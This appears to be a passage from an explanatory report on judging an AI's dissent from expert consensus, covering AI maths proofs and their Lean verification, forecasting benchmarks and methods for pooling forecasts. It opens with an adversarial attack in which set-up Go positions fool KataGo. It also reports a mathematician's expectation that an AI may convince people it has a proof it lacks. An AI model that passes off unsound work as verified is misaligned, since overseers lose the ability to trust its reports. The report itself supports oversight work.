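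KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. In 2024 the researchers reported that a newly trained attacker still beat the strengthened version 91% of the time, and that two other defences also failed. It seems reasonable for a spectator to believe a chess engine over a room full of grandmasters, but the Go attack suggests an exception for positions that someone may have set up to fool the machine. KataGo's judgement had been excellent in millions of normal games, but those games contained very few rings of this sort, so its record was almost no evidence of how well it would judge them. A competent amateur looking at the board could have seen the danger.

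### What it costs to check

Some refutations are harder to check than others. To verify the Jacobian counterexample, a mathematician only needs to calculate one determinant and see where three points go, which takes minutes with ordinary algebra software. The refutation of the unit distance conjecture involves infinitely many sets of points, so a checker needs a proof that covers all of them. To verify a refutation of ETH, a checker has to confirm that an algorithm gives the right answer on every possible puzzle and never takes too long. Checking that proof by hand may take weeks.

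Producing results has become cheap compared with checking them. OpenAI says it spent less than $2,000 on each of ten results it released in August (Willison 2026). A specialist who needed a week for each of the 722 manuscripts from October would take about 14 years to read them all. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes evaluating written proofs as labour-intensive and error-prone even for humans, and says AI systems are not yet reliable enough to evaluate advanced material. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood, one of Alon's co-authors, expects that it will often be easier for an AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one.

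Lean takes over much of this work. OpenAI says it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, on 1 September 2026 and had a proof verified in Lean by 6 September. Such a fast result may still be expensive, since Willison estimates that 300 billion tokens of output would have cost $15 million at public prices.

Even after a Lean check, as Gasarch noted, people have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives the example of a misstated Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version that doesn't exclude zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept this version as a meaningful statement, but nobody will be able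 to prove it.

A formal statement that claims too little is more dangerous, because an AI can prove it correctly and a careless reader may take that as a proof of the real theorem. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 in which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered more. Still, an overseer who assumed that the main theorem of every result with Lean code was formally verified would have been wrong about 13% of the time.

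Reading a theorem's formal statement can be a big job in itself. The company Axiom used AI to verify the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills many thousands of journal pages. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them not yet in Lean's human-checked library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most irregular groups, and thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is decent evidence, since a random mistake would probably have made the statement false and therefore unprovable, but it doesn't rule out a mistake that made the statement easier to prove.

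Someone also has to run the code. When Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem, the same author's computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the result until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean is also software, and it recently had a soundness bug, a type of flaw that can let a checker accept a proof of something false.

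In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about AI but worry that a rush to formalize everything would probably do lasting damage. Readers also want proofs they can understand. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a prediction that people will eventually read the new proofs, repair them where necessary and write clearer versions, but that this will take time. AI may speed up the rewriting. According to the same post, most of OpenAI's papers were hard to read even for experts, but when Lance asked Claude for a better-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, he got one.

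### Why so many of these results are refutations

A list of cases where AI contradicted experts leaves out the cases where AI proved what experts already believed. One such case is the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and Chandra and colleagues mention another, a proof of the "dying percolation conjecture" about random networks. A reader who looks only at the contradictions will get the impression that experts are usually wrong.

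Even a complete list of AI results could give that impression if false conjectures are easier to settle than true ones. Suppose mathematicians believe 2,000 conjectures, each with 97% confidence, and are perfectly calibrated, so 60 are false. An AI finds counterexamples to a third of the false ones and proofs of 1% of the true ones, which gives 20 refutations and about 19 proofs. About half of its results contradict the experts, even though the experts' confidence was exactly right.

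There are good reasons to think that refuting a conjecture is easier than proving it. When Gowers first heard about the unit distance result, he mistakenly thought the AI had proved the conjecture, and he spent the evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished. He was relieved to learn the next day that it was a disproof, because a proof seemed to require a major new idea, while he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He doesn't claim that this is what happened, and he expects AI to solve problems that will be harder to explain away.

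According to Bloom, a human looking for the same counterexample would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős believed, expect other number systems to be worth exploring, and know enough of a difficult branch of number theory to complete the work. The AI met all four conditions, while few people met even two. Arul Shankar read the model's recorded reasoning and found that most of it was a search for a counterexample. An AI has no career to protect, so it can work for a long time on an approach that most mathematicians would consider a waste of time.

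Wood believes that the experts who studied the AI's proof would have found a counterexample themselves if someone had assembled them a month earlier and they had spent as much time looking for one, but nobody had any reason to assemble them. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) offers some evidence that the solution was within reach. Its system, which used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, reached the central structure of OpenAI's construction after 15 rounds of exploration. But its designers already knew that the conjecture was false, so they had a better reason to try the problem than anyone had before May. If Wood is right, an AI's contrarian claim can be useful even to an overseer who doesn't believe it, because experts can use it to decide where to look.

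### The attempts that nobody sees

Companies choose which results to announce. OpenAI describes the August release in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* as "a selection", and Willison remarks that the company didn't say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. Wood likewise complains that the unit distance result doesn't show how often AI has wrongly claimed to have a proof. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* accepts the famous successes as an "existence proof" that AI can contribute to research, but says that a fixed set of problems is needed to measure how often it succeeds.

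Epoch AI looks for open problems whose solutions a computer can check automatically, and *OpenProblemBench* (2026) selected its 82 problems partly because proposed solutions would be comparatively easy to check. This makes sense for a benchmark, but an AI's results on such problems are a poor guide to how well it will answer questions like whether a drug is safe, where checking a single answer might take years.

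TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model behind the October release about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems. An overseer who has just received a claim instead needs to know what share of the model's claims were right. Suppose all 372 results are sound and OpenAI discarded the model's other claims as faulty. If the model had claimed success on 400 problems, its claims would deserve about 93% confidence before anyone checked them, compared with about 19% if it had claimed success on 2,000.

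OpenAI was more open about a smaller test in February 2026. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents the company's attempts at all ten problems in First Proof, a set of research problems whose authors had solved them but not published the solutions. After hearing from experts, OpenAI thought at least five attempts were probably correct, according to dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Experts had rejected one that the company had earlier been confident about, and several others were still under review. So perhaps half of the attempts held up, while OpenAI withdrew fewer than one in 200 of the October manuscripts. The models improved a great deal in those eight months, but outsiders could also see the failures in February.

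## What kind of track record earns an AI a hearing against the consensus?

An AI's overall accuracy can mislead an overseer, even when it is calculated from a complete list of successes and failures. In most large tests the AI and the experts agree on most questions, and an overseer can learn little from those questions about who is right when the two disagree. A more useful figure is the AI's *record on disagreements*, which is how often it was right when it contradicted the consensus.

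### Right overall, wrong in disputes

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy *a*, the experts answer them with accuracy *e*, and neither side's mistakes depend on the other's. They disagree when exactly one side is right. The AI alone is right with probability *a*(1 − *e*), and the experts alone are right with probability (1 − *a*)*e*, so

chance that the AI is right, given a disagreement = *a*(1 − *e*) / [*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*]

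Suppose an AI that is right 95% of the time answers 10,000 questions. If the experts are right 90% of the time, the AI alone is right on 950 questions and the experts alone on 450, so the AI is right in 68% of these disputes. If the experts are right 99% of the time, the counts are 95 and 495, and the AI is right in only 16%. The AI's accuracy is the same in both cases, so an overseer who knows only that figure can't tell whether to side with the AI or with the experts when they disagree.

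The AI's odds of winning a dispute are its odds of being right on any question divided by the experts' odds, which gives 19/9 in the first case and 19/99 in the second. It wins most disputes only if it is more accurate than the experts overall. To win nine disputes in ten against experts who are 99% accurate, it could make only about one mistake in 900 questions, and few tests are long enough to establish an error rate that low.

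In the recurring example, well-calibrated experts give a claim a 3% chance of being true, so they are right 97% of the time when they reject such claims. If a 95% accurate AI asserts one, Bayes' rule with a likelihood ratio of 19 gives the AI a 37% chance of being right.

An AI that learned from the experts' own writings will probably share some of their mistakes. Let *b* be the chance that both sides are wrong. The AI alone is right with probability 1 − *e* − *b*, and the experts alone with probability 1 − *a* − *b*. Raising *b* lowers both probabilities by the same amount, which makes disagreements rarer and favours whichever side is more accurate overall. Against the 90% experts, *b* would be 0.5% if the two sides' mistakes were independent. If it is really 3%, the AI is right in 78% of disputes. Against the 99% experts, raising *b* from 0.05% to 0.8% cuts the share of disputes in which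 the AI is right from 16% to under 5%.

A bigger weakness of the formula is that it treats accuracy as constant. An AI might be right about 99% of new plastic pipes and 60% of old iron ones, and most of its disputes with the engineers will be about the iron ones. An overseer with enough past disputes can skip the formula and count how often each side was right, preferably using disputes in which the experts were about as sure as they are now.

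### Scoring probabilities

Forecasters usually give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The *Brier skill score* compares the AI with a baseline, such as the expert consensus:

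skill = 1 − (AI's Brier score / consensus's Brier score)

A positive figure means that the AI was more accurate than the consensus, and −1 means that its Brier score was twice as high.

An AI with a bad skill score can still be worth hearing. Suppose the AI gives 90% to each of 100 claims, the experts give each of them 3%, and 20 come true. The experts' Brier score is 0.189 and the AI's is 0.65, which gives the AI a very poor skill score of −2.4. Yet the claims came true almost seven times as often as the experts expected. In the water main example, where digging was worthwhile above 5%, an overseer should dig every time this AI raises the alarm. The AI's dissent is worth hearing if the rate at which its claims come true is clearly above 3%, even though the rate would have to exceed 46.5% for the AI to beat the experts on the Brier score.

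### Disputes with a prediction market

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) compared forecasts from ten language models with prices on Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market. It used 150 yes-or-no markets, 30 each from politics, sports, macroeconomics, science and technology, and finance. All resolved after October 2025, the latest knowledge cutoff claimed by any of the models' makers. Each model made forecasts at five points in a market's life, from just after opening to just before closing, both with and without web search, for a total of 15,000 forecasts. The search tool was supposed to return only material from before the forecast date, and the models never saw the market price.

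With web search, none of the ten models beat the market overall, though Claude Opus 4.5 came closest with a skill score of −0.068. Four models, including Claude at +0.167, beat the market just after it opened, when few people had traded. Just before closing, Claude scored −0.829 and most of the others scored lower. Those late scores probably look worse than they are, because a market about to close is usually nearly right. If the market's Brier score is 0.01, for example, an AI with a Brier score of 0.02 has a skill score of −1.

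Lee and colleagues also looked at the 303 forecasts in which Claude differed from the price by more than 20 percentage points:

| Market price | Claude's skill, all forecasts | Strong disagreements | Claude's win rate in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | +0.301 | 68 | 80.9% |
| 30–40% or 60–70% | +0.074 | 52 | 65.4% |
| 10–30% or 70–90% | −0.188 | 102 | Not reported |
| Below 10% or above 90% | −0.692 | 81 | 19.8% |

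An overseer who sided with Claude whenever it strongly disagreed with the market would have done well when the market was unsure and badly when the market was nearly certain. The recurring example, in which experts put the probability at 3%, belongs in the bottom row of the table.

That row is more favourable to Claude than it first appears. Lee and colleagues don't define a win, but it most naturally means that Claude's forecast was closer to the outcome than the market price was. In a market priced below 10% or above 90%, Claude could then win only if the unlikely outcome occurred. The market's prices implied at most 8 such outcomes in the 81 disputes, but Claude won 16. If that reading is right, Claude and the market were both too confident, and a forecast somewhere between theirs would have beaten both.

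The samples are too small to rely on, though, and *TimeSeek* has no confidence intervals. If the disputes were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 70% to 88% for the toss-ups and from 13% to 30% for the near-certain markets. But they aren't independent, because one market can supply five forecasts. The 81 disputes could come from as few as 17 markets, and a couple of surprising results could account for most of the wins.

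### When the AI can see the consensus

Claude didn't know in these tests that it was contradicting anyone. An AI that knows the consensus can consider it before dissenting, but it can also copy it. The difference matters a good deal in ForecastBench, which has tested newer systems than *TimeSeek* did. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The standard prompt for the second half includes a market price from ten days before the forecast is due.

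In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above them on market questions. A test of whether Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, which is no real evidence of a difference but doesn't show that they are equal. The institute says the results fit parity better than outperformance.

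In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) explains an index that gives 50 points to someone who always says 50% and 100 to an infallible oracle. On this index, superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. A forecaster would also score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to everything that happened and 31.1% to everything that didn't, so even the best are far from the oracle's score.

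Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters made their predictions once, in July 2024, working largely alone, while the AI systems have kept improving and answer newer questions. The institute adjusts for how hard the questions were, but concedes that this becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment also notes that forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. An AI that copies the market price will be about as accurate as the market, but will have almost no record on questions where it disagrees with the market.

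Good Judgment's other evidence is a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters were certain of a rate cut, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s and the AI's forecast dipped below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, so the superforecasters beat the consensus, but it has only about eight scheduled meetings a year, and on any one of them a forecaster who is certain gets the best score if the outcome goes their way.

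In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared the accuracy of 527 ForecastBench entries with that of the market price. Each entry had at least 50 resolved market questions. After a correction for multiple tests, 442 entries were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was significantly more accurate. The test is somewhat harsh because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which is ten days newer than the price in the prompt. But Dominus also calculated the score a forecaster would get by copying the older price, and 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard did no better than that.

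ForecastBench's own baseline models show the effect most clearly. They score 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 when they are given it. Simply repeating the price would have scored 70.9, so their departures from it made them less accurate on average.

Cassi's entry (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017) did beat the due-date price before the correction. Dominus argues that it is fair to leave these two uncorrected because other people had already singled them out. That seems right for the superforecasters but less convincing for Cassi, because the institute had singled it out for ranking high on much the same questions. A superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* had warned that with enough AI entries, one would eventually pass the human mark by chance.

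Dominus also sorted 423,396 forecasts by market price and found, as *TimeSeek* did, that forecasters do best relative to the market when the market is least certain. Among the strongest entries, the pattern was less than half as large. Both datasets therefore suggest that an overseer should be more willing to listen to a dissenting AI when the consensus is unsure, though neither can establish how much weight a dissent deserves when experts put the probability at 3%. These markets are also a demanding baseline, so an AI that can't beat traders with money at stake might still do better than a panel of engineers whose forecasts nobody has scored.

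### Bots against professionals

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids some of these problems by giving AI systems and ten professional forecasters the same live questions and hiding the professionals' answers from the bots. In spring 2026, the ten best bots as a team trailed the professionals by 1.25 points per question over 99 questions, with a 95% interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. A year earlier, a similar team had trailed by 20 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer gap of 0.26 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

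The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the overall result was close because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. An overseer who reads that a system "won 64% of the time" should therefore ask how large its losses were.

The Metaculus Cup is a more public contest, with about fifty questions a season. Humans took the top two places in spring. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that on 20 August a bot led the summer Cup and AIs held five of the top ten places. In September, *The Economist* reported that AI now beats some of the best human forecasters. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cites the Cup as evidence for the stronger claim that AI equals or beats top human performance.

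A tournament of fifty questions leaves a lot of room for luck. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, only two humans and two AIs from the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer. De Neufville compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. The tournaments do show that an overseer can no longer dismiss a forecast merely because a machine made it, but an overseer can't tell from the rankings who was right when the bots and the humans disagreed.

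### Hurricanes

Hurricane forecasters get much faster feedback. The US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's position and wind speed every six hours, for up to five days ahead. Its annual verification reports compare these forecasts and those of the underlying computer models with what the storms did. The error in position is the distance between the forecast and actual positions of the storm's centre. The reports measure skill against a simple statistical baseline. They also compare models on the same set of forecasts, which ForecastBench can't do for its superforecasters and AIs.

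Google DeepMind's AI hurricane model had its first Atlantic season in 2025. In preliminary figures from the meteorologist Brian McNoldy, its average position error at five days was 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the US government's main global model. It also did better than the National Hurricane Center's official forecasts.

That October, when Melissa was still a tropical storm, about 40 of this model's 50 runs showed it reaching Category 5, the top of the scale. Philippe Papin, one of the center's forecasters, wrote that he wasn't ready to forecast that. He forecast Category 4, which already meant unusually fast intensification. Melissa reached Category 5 and hit Jamaica at that strength.

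Papin moved a long way toward the AI's answer without adopting it, which was reasonable even though the AI turned out to be right. The model had forecast well that season, but only two storms had reached Category 5 that year before Melissa. Forecasts for the same storm also aren't independent. A ten-day storm produces about forty, and if the model gets the steering winds wrong, most of them may be wrong in the same way. The Atlantic had 13 named storms in 2025, so the overseer has closer to 13 independent tests than several hundred.

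### How many disagreements are enough?

The number of resolved disputes an overseer needs depends on what the overseer wants to know. Suppose an AI asserts 20 independent claims, and experts give each a 3% chance of being true. If the AI's dissent is worthless and the experts' estimates are accurate, the chance that three or more claims come true is 2%. If 20% of the AI's contrarian claims are right, that chance is 79%. So about twenty resolved disputes are usually enough to show that an AI with a 20% success rate deserves a hearing.

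Twenty claims aren't enough to show how much weight the AI deserves. If 4 of the 20 come true, its real success rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 42%. Showing that the AI isn't worth following takes even more claims. It would have to be wrong 59 times in a row before the overseer could be 95% confident that its success rate was below 5%, where digging stops being worthwhile.

It takes far more data to distinguish two sources that are nearly equal. An AI that wins 60% of its disputes needs about 200 of them for a good chance of showing that it beats a coin toss. On the spring figures from Metaculus, a lead of 1.25 points per question would need about 830 questions to become statistically significant. The summer gap of 0.26 would need roughly 19,000, if scores varied as much as in spring. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, describes a live test of another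 system on 64 markets. The system's developers said that was too few to distinguish its performance from the market's.

A long list of forecasts may contain hardly any disputes. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket over 16 races, assuming a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still undecided. The superforecasters and the market favoured different candidates only in Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the eventual winner a 52% chance and the market gave him 43%. If an AI rejects the experts' view on one question in fifty, an overseer needs a thousand resolved questions to collect twenty disputes.

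Overseers can collect disputes between an AI and experts more easily from routine work. A water company, for example, could ask the AI about hundreds of minor faults that its engineers think unlikely and that a routine inspection will confirm or rule out within a month. The company should record each dispute before anyone knows the outcome, since people tend to remember the striking ones. It should also count five alarms about the same water main as one dispute.

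### New subjects, distant dates and new versions

An AI's record on minor faults may not apply to burst mains. In *TimeSeek*, Claude beat the market in sports (+0.294) and macroeconomics (+0.163), but did badly in politics (−0.379) and worse in finance (−0.609). A change of tools can also matter. GPT-5.2 almost matched the market in politics without web search (−0.005) but fell to −0.484 with it. These figures also lack confidence intervals, but gaps this large are a good reason to keep a separate record for each subject.

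The form of the question also matters. Alexander reports that about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found AIs significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Overseers often need these forecasts because they want to know what will happen if they act. Experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement but still rate the best superforecasters above AI on these questions. He also describes AI progress as an anomaly that human and AI forecasters have both repeatedly underestimated. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems (famous open questions in mathematics) within the year, and it has since done so.

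Long-range forecasts hardly ever produce a track record. For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked two AI systems for the probability that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three may have reasoned from the same evidence in the same way, and nobody will be able to score the forecasts for more than a decade.

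He also asked about a US–China treaty to slow down AI, a cause his own movement has backed heavily. The systems put the chance at 1% and 2.2%. He decided that AI forecasters were probably not reliable on this question, and admitted that it looked bad to reject them the first time they seriously challenged his views. He may be right that they are unreliable here, since AI experts have sometimes beaten superforecasters at predicting AI. But an overseer who sees the forecast before deciding whether a track record applies to it can excuse any rejection. It is better to decide beforehand which questions the record covers, and to apply the same limits to welcome forecasts.

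One version's track record may be a poor guide to the next version. The Metaculus bot team went from 20 points behind the professionals to almost level in about a year, so an old record can badly understate a new system. It can also overstate one, if an update that improves average accuracy makes the AI more confident when it contradicts people. Keeping the old version doesn't solve this, because its knowledge goes out of date. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a benchmark on which models' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged.

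The overseer could test the new version on old disputes, but that version may have read how they ended. Telling it to ignore what it knows doesn't work well. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores between models pretending not to know the answers and models that had never seen them. Searches restricted to earlier dates can also leak answers. A safer method is to run both versions for a few months on questions that are still unresolved and compare where they disagree with the experts. If the new version mostly disagrees on the same claims as the old one, the old track record is still a fair guide. If it disagrees on different claims, the overseer should start a new record.

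## How should an AI's dissent be combined with the views of experts and superforecasters?

An overseer who has track records for an AI, an expert panel and perhaps a team of superforecasters still has to combine their probabilities into one, which statisticians call *pooling*. The overseer has to choose how much weight to give each source and how to average the probabilities, and the averaging method can change the result as much as the weights.

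### Two ways to average 3% and 90%

Suppose the overseer gives the AI a third of the weight and the experts two thirds. Averaging the probabilities gives

(1/3 × 90%) + (2/3 × 3%) = 32%

The other common method averages *log-odds*, the logarithms of the odds. The AI's odds of 9 to 1 have a natural logarithm of 2.20, and the experts' odds of 3 to 97 have a natural logarithm of −3.48. The weighted average is −1.58, which corresponds to a probability of 17%.

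The results differ because 3% and 0.03% are almost the same as probabilities but far apart in log-odds. If the experts had said 0.03%, the average of the probabilities would have fallen only from 32% to 30%, but the log-odds average would have fallen from 17% to under 1%. Likewise, raising the AI's estimate from 90% to 99.9% raises the average of the probabilities to 35% and the log-odds average to 50%, so log-odds averaging is risky when a source is prone to wild overconfidence.

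Averaging probabilities makes sense if the overseer thinks one source is wrong but doesn't know which. For example, the AI may have either found a real pattern in the sensor log or misread the units. If there is a one in three chance that the AI's 90% is the right figure to use, and otherwise the experts' 3% is, the probability of the claim is 32%. Averaging log-odds makes more sense if both sources have much the same evidence and each has somewhat misjudged its strength.

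New evidence affects the result differently depending on whether the overseer pools log-odds or probabilities. Suppose an inspection turns up something four times as likely if the water main is failing than if it isn't. Pooling log-odds gives 45% whether the sources update before the pooling or the overseer updates the pooled figure afterwards. Pooling probabilities gives 40% if the sources update first and 65% if the overseer updates afterwards. If one source is right and the other wrong, 65% is correct, because the finding also makes it more likely that the AI is right, so its weight should rise from 33% to 63%.

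*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) compared the two averages on 123 events that 44 superforecasters had predicted. Averaging log-odds did slightly better, with a Brier score of 0.128 against 0.132. This is weak evidence about which average is better when forecasts are as far apart as 3% and 90%, because superforecasters probably rarely disagree that much.

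### How the Good Judgment Project pooled forecasts

The Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers and won a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Its researchers invented the label "superforecaster" for the top 2% in each season. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, describe how the project combined forecasts in the final season:

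1. It kept only recent forecasts, which meant the latest 20% for ordinary teams and the latest 73% for superforecasters.
2. It weighted people mainly by past accuracy. The most accurate person in the ordinary teams got about 16 times the weight of the median one, and among superforecasters about 13 times.
3. It *extremized* the weighted average, pushing it away from 50%.

The formula for the last step turns an average *p* into

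*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

The project used an exponent *a* of 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for superforecasters. With an exponent of 1.5, an average forecast of 70% becomes 78%, and 30% becomes 22%.

According to *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, the simple mean of the volunteers' forecasts was less accurate than the project's prediction market, but team forecasts beat the market once the researchers applied all three steps. Choosing better forecasters helped more. In the final season, a plain average of forecasts from 139 superforecasters had a Brier score 15% lower than the full algorithm achieved with 430 ordinary forecasters.

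An overseer who adds an AI to such a system should be careful with the first step, because an AI can issue a new forecast every hour, and a filter that keeps the latest 20% of forecasts might soon keep only the AI's.

### When extremizing is justified

Satopää and colleagues explain extremizing with two coins in a basket, one fair and one two-headed. Someone draws a coin, flips it, and gets heads. Two forecasters who see the flip should each put the chance that the coin is two-headed at 2/3, and pooling their views should also give 2/3. But if each saw a *different* flip of the coin, and both were heads, the right answer is 4/5. Any average of their forecasts is still 2/3, while extremizing with an exponent of 2 gives 4/5.

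So extremizing is right only when forecasters have separate rather than shared evidence, and the overseer can't tell which they have from the forecasts alone. The average of a superforecaster team often needs little or no extremizing, because its members have already told each other what they know. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) notes that some theorists recommend log-odds averaging for independent, well-calibrated sources. In the coin example, the log-odds average is also 2/3, so this method isn't enough when the evidence is fully independent.

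*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* adds a second justification. Someone who should say 1% can easily err upward to 10%, but can't err downward by nine points. Random errors therefore pull the average toward 50%, but not the median.

*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* warns that the exponent is also one more number an analyst can get wrong. A bigger problem for contrarian claims is that the standard formula pushes forecasts away from 50%, which is often the wrong starting point. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* says they should be pushed away from the prior probability. Suppose 3% of mains like this one burst each winter, and an AI and an inspection team with entirely separate evidence each arrive at 10%. Each has found evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3.6, so together they justify 29%. The standard formula with an exponent of 2 gives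 1.2%, which is below the 3% base rate even though both forecasts were above it.

Extremizing can also lead overseers to dismiss a correct dissenter. Suppose nine engineers say 3%, the AI says 90%, and all ten get equal weight. The average is 11.7%, above the 5% at which digging is worthwhile. Extremizing with an exponent of 1.5 lowers it to 4.6%, so the company doesn't dig up the main. That would be reasonable if the nine engineers had separate reasons for doubt, but if they all relied on the same sensor log, the company has discarded the only new information it had.

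### Weights from tests and weights from contributions

Equal weights ignore the track records the overseer has collected. The best-known way of turning test results into weights is the *classical model*, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Each expert answers questions from their own field to which the analyst already knows the answers. For each quantity, such as the pressure at which a pipe failed, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The true value should fall below these figures 5%, 50% and 95% of the time, respectively.

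The analyst then gives each expert a calibration score, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss by at least as much as this one did, and a narrowness score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. Suppose an engineer scores 0.4 for calibration and 1 for narrowness, and an AI scores 0.02 and 2. The products are 0.4 and 0.04, so the engineer gets 91% of the weight even though the AI's ranges are narrower.

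An AI may have seen the answers to test questions in its training data. Douven asked 15 language models about 254 prediction market questions and found that the leading models seemed 35.8% better than small ones that run on a personal computer. The gap shrank to 8.9% on questions settled after all the models' training data ended. A water company could avoid this problem by testing its AI on unpublished inspection results.

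Another drawback of Cooke's scores for this purpose is that they measure how good a source is on its own. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, instead measure how much each person improves the group's forecasts. They compare how accurate the group is with and without that person, average the difference over many questions, and give weight only to people whose effect is positive.

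This can make a large difference for an AI that dissents. The AI from the previous section gave 90% to each of 100 claims, of which 20 came true. Its Brier score was 0.65, against 0.189 for the experts, who gave each claim 3%, so a weight based on individual accuracy would be close to zero. Yet if its forecasts are averaged equally with those of nine such experts, the group's score improves from 0.189 to 0.167. The AI improves the group's score as long as more than about 7% of its contrarian claims are right. An AI that always repeats the consensus would have a much better individual score but wouldn't improve the group's.

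Budescu and Chen tested their method on 1,233 people who forecast almost 200 current events. It beat both equal weights and weights based on individual performance, and they found a similar result with economic forecasts from the European Central Bank. Slides from the Good Judgment Project describe the approach as "weighting people who have knowledge against the crowd". The method needs a history of settled questions. How much a member contributes to forecasts about pipes also depends on who else was on the panel, so the overseer should recalculate that contribution when the panel changes.

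### The surprisingly popular answer

In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a method for cases where a dissenter has no track record. People answer a question and guess how others will answer it. The method then selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if most people reject it.

Suppose a water company asks 100 engineers whether a type of valve fails in hard frost. Thirty say yes because they have seen an unpublished test. They know that most of their colleagues haven't seen it, so they predict that only 20% will say yes. The other 70 have never heard of the test. They say no and predict that 5% will say yes. "Yes" is the surprisingly popular answer because 30% chose it, compared with an average prediction of 9.5%. The method therefore picks "yes", even though 70% said no.

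The method works here because the informed minority understands why the majority is wrong, while the majority doesn't know there is anything to disagree about. Prelec and his colleagues use the example of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes, and those who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect this mistake. In tests on US state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

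The mathematical argument for choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer assumes that people answer honestly and share a model of how the evidence arises. Otherwise the method can favor a fringe theory. If 10% of people believe a theory and everyone else guesses that only 4% do, it will be surprisingly popular whether or not it is true.

A single AI is one vote in such a poll, however confident it is. Its ability to predict the experts' answers isn't a sign of special knowledge, since it has read what they wrote. A poll of several different models might work if some of them had data that they knew the others lacked. The most promising use is probably to poll the experts after the AI has dissented. If 15% of them privately think the AI is right, and they expected only 3% to think so, the claim has more support than the official consensus suggests.

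### An AI and a prediction market

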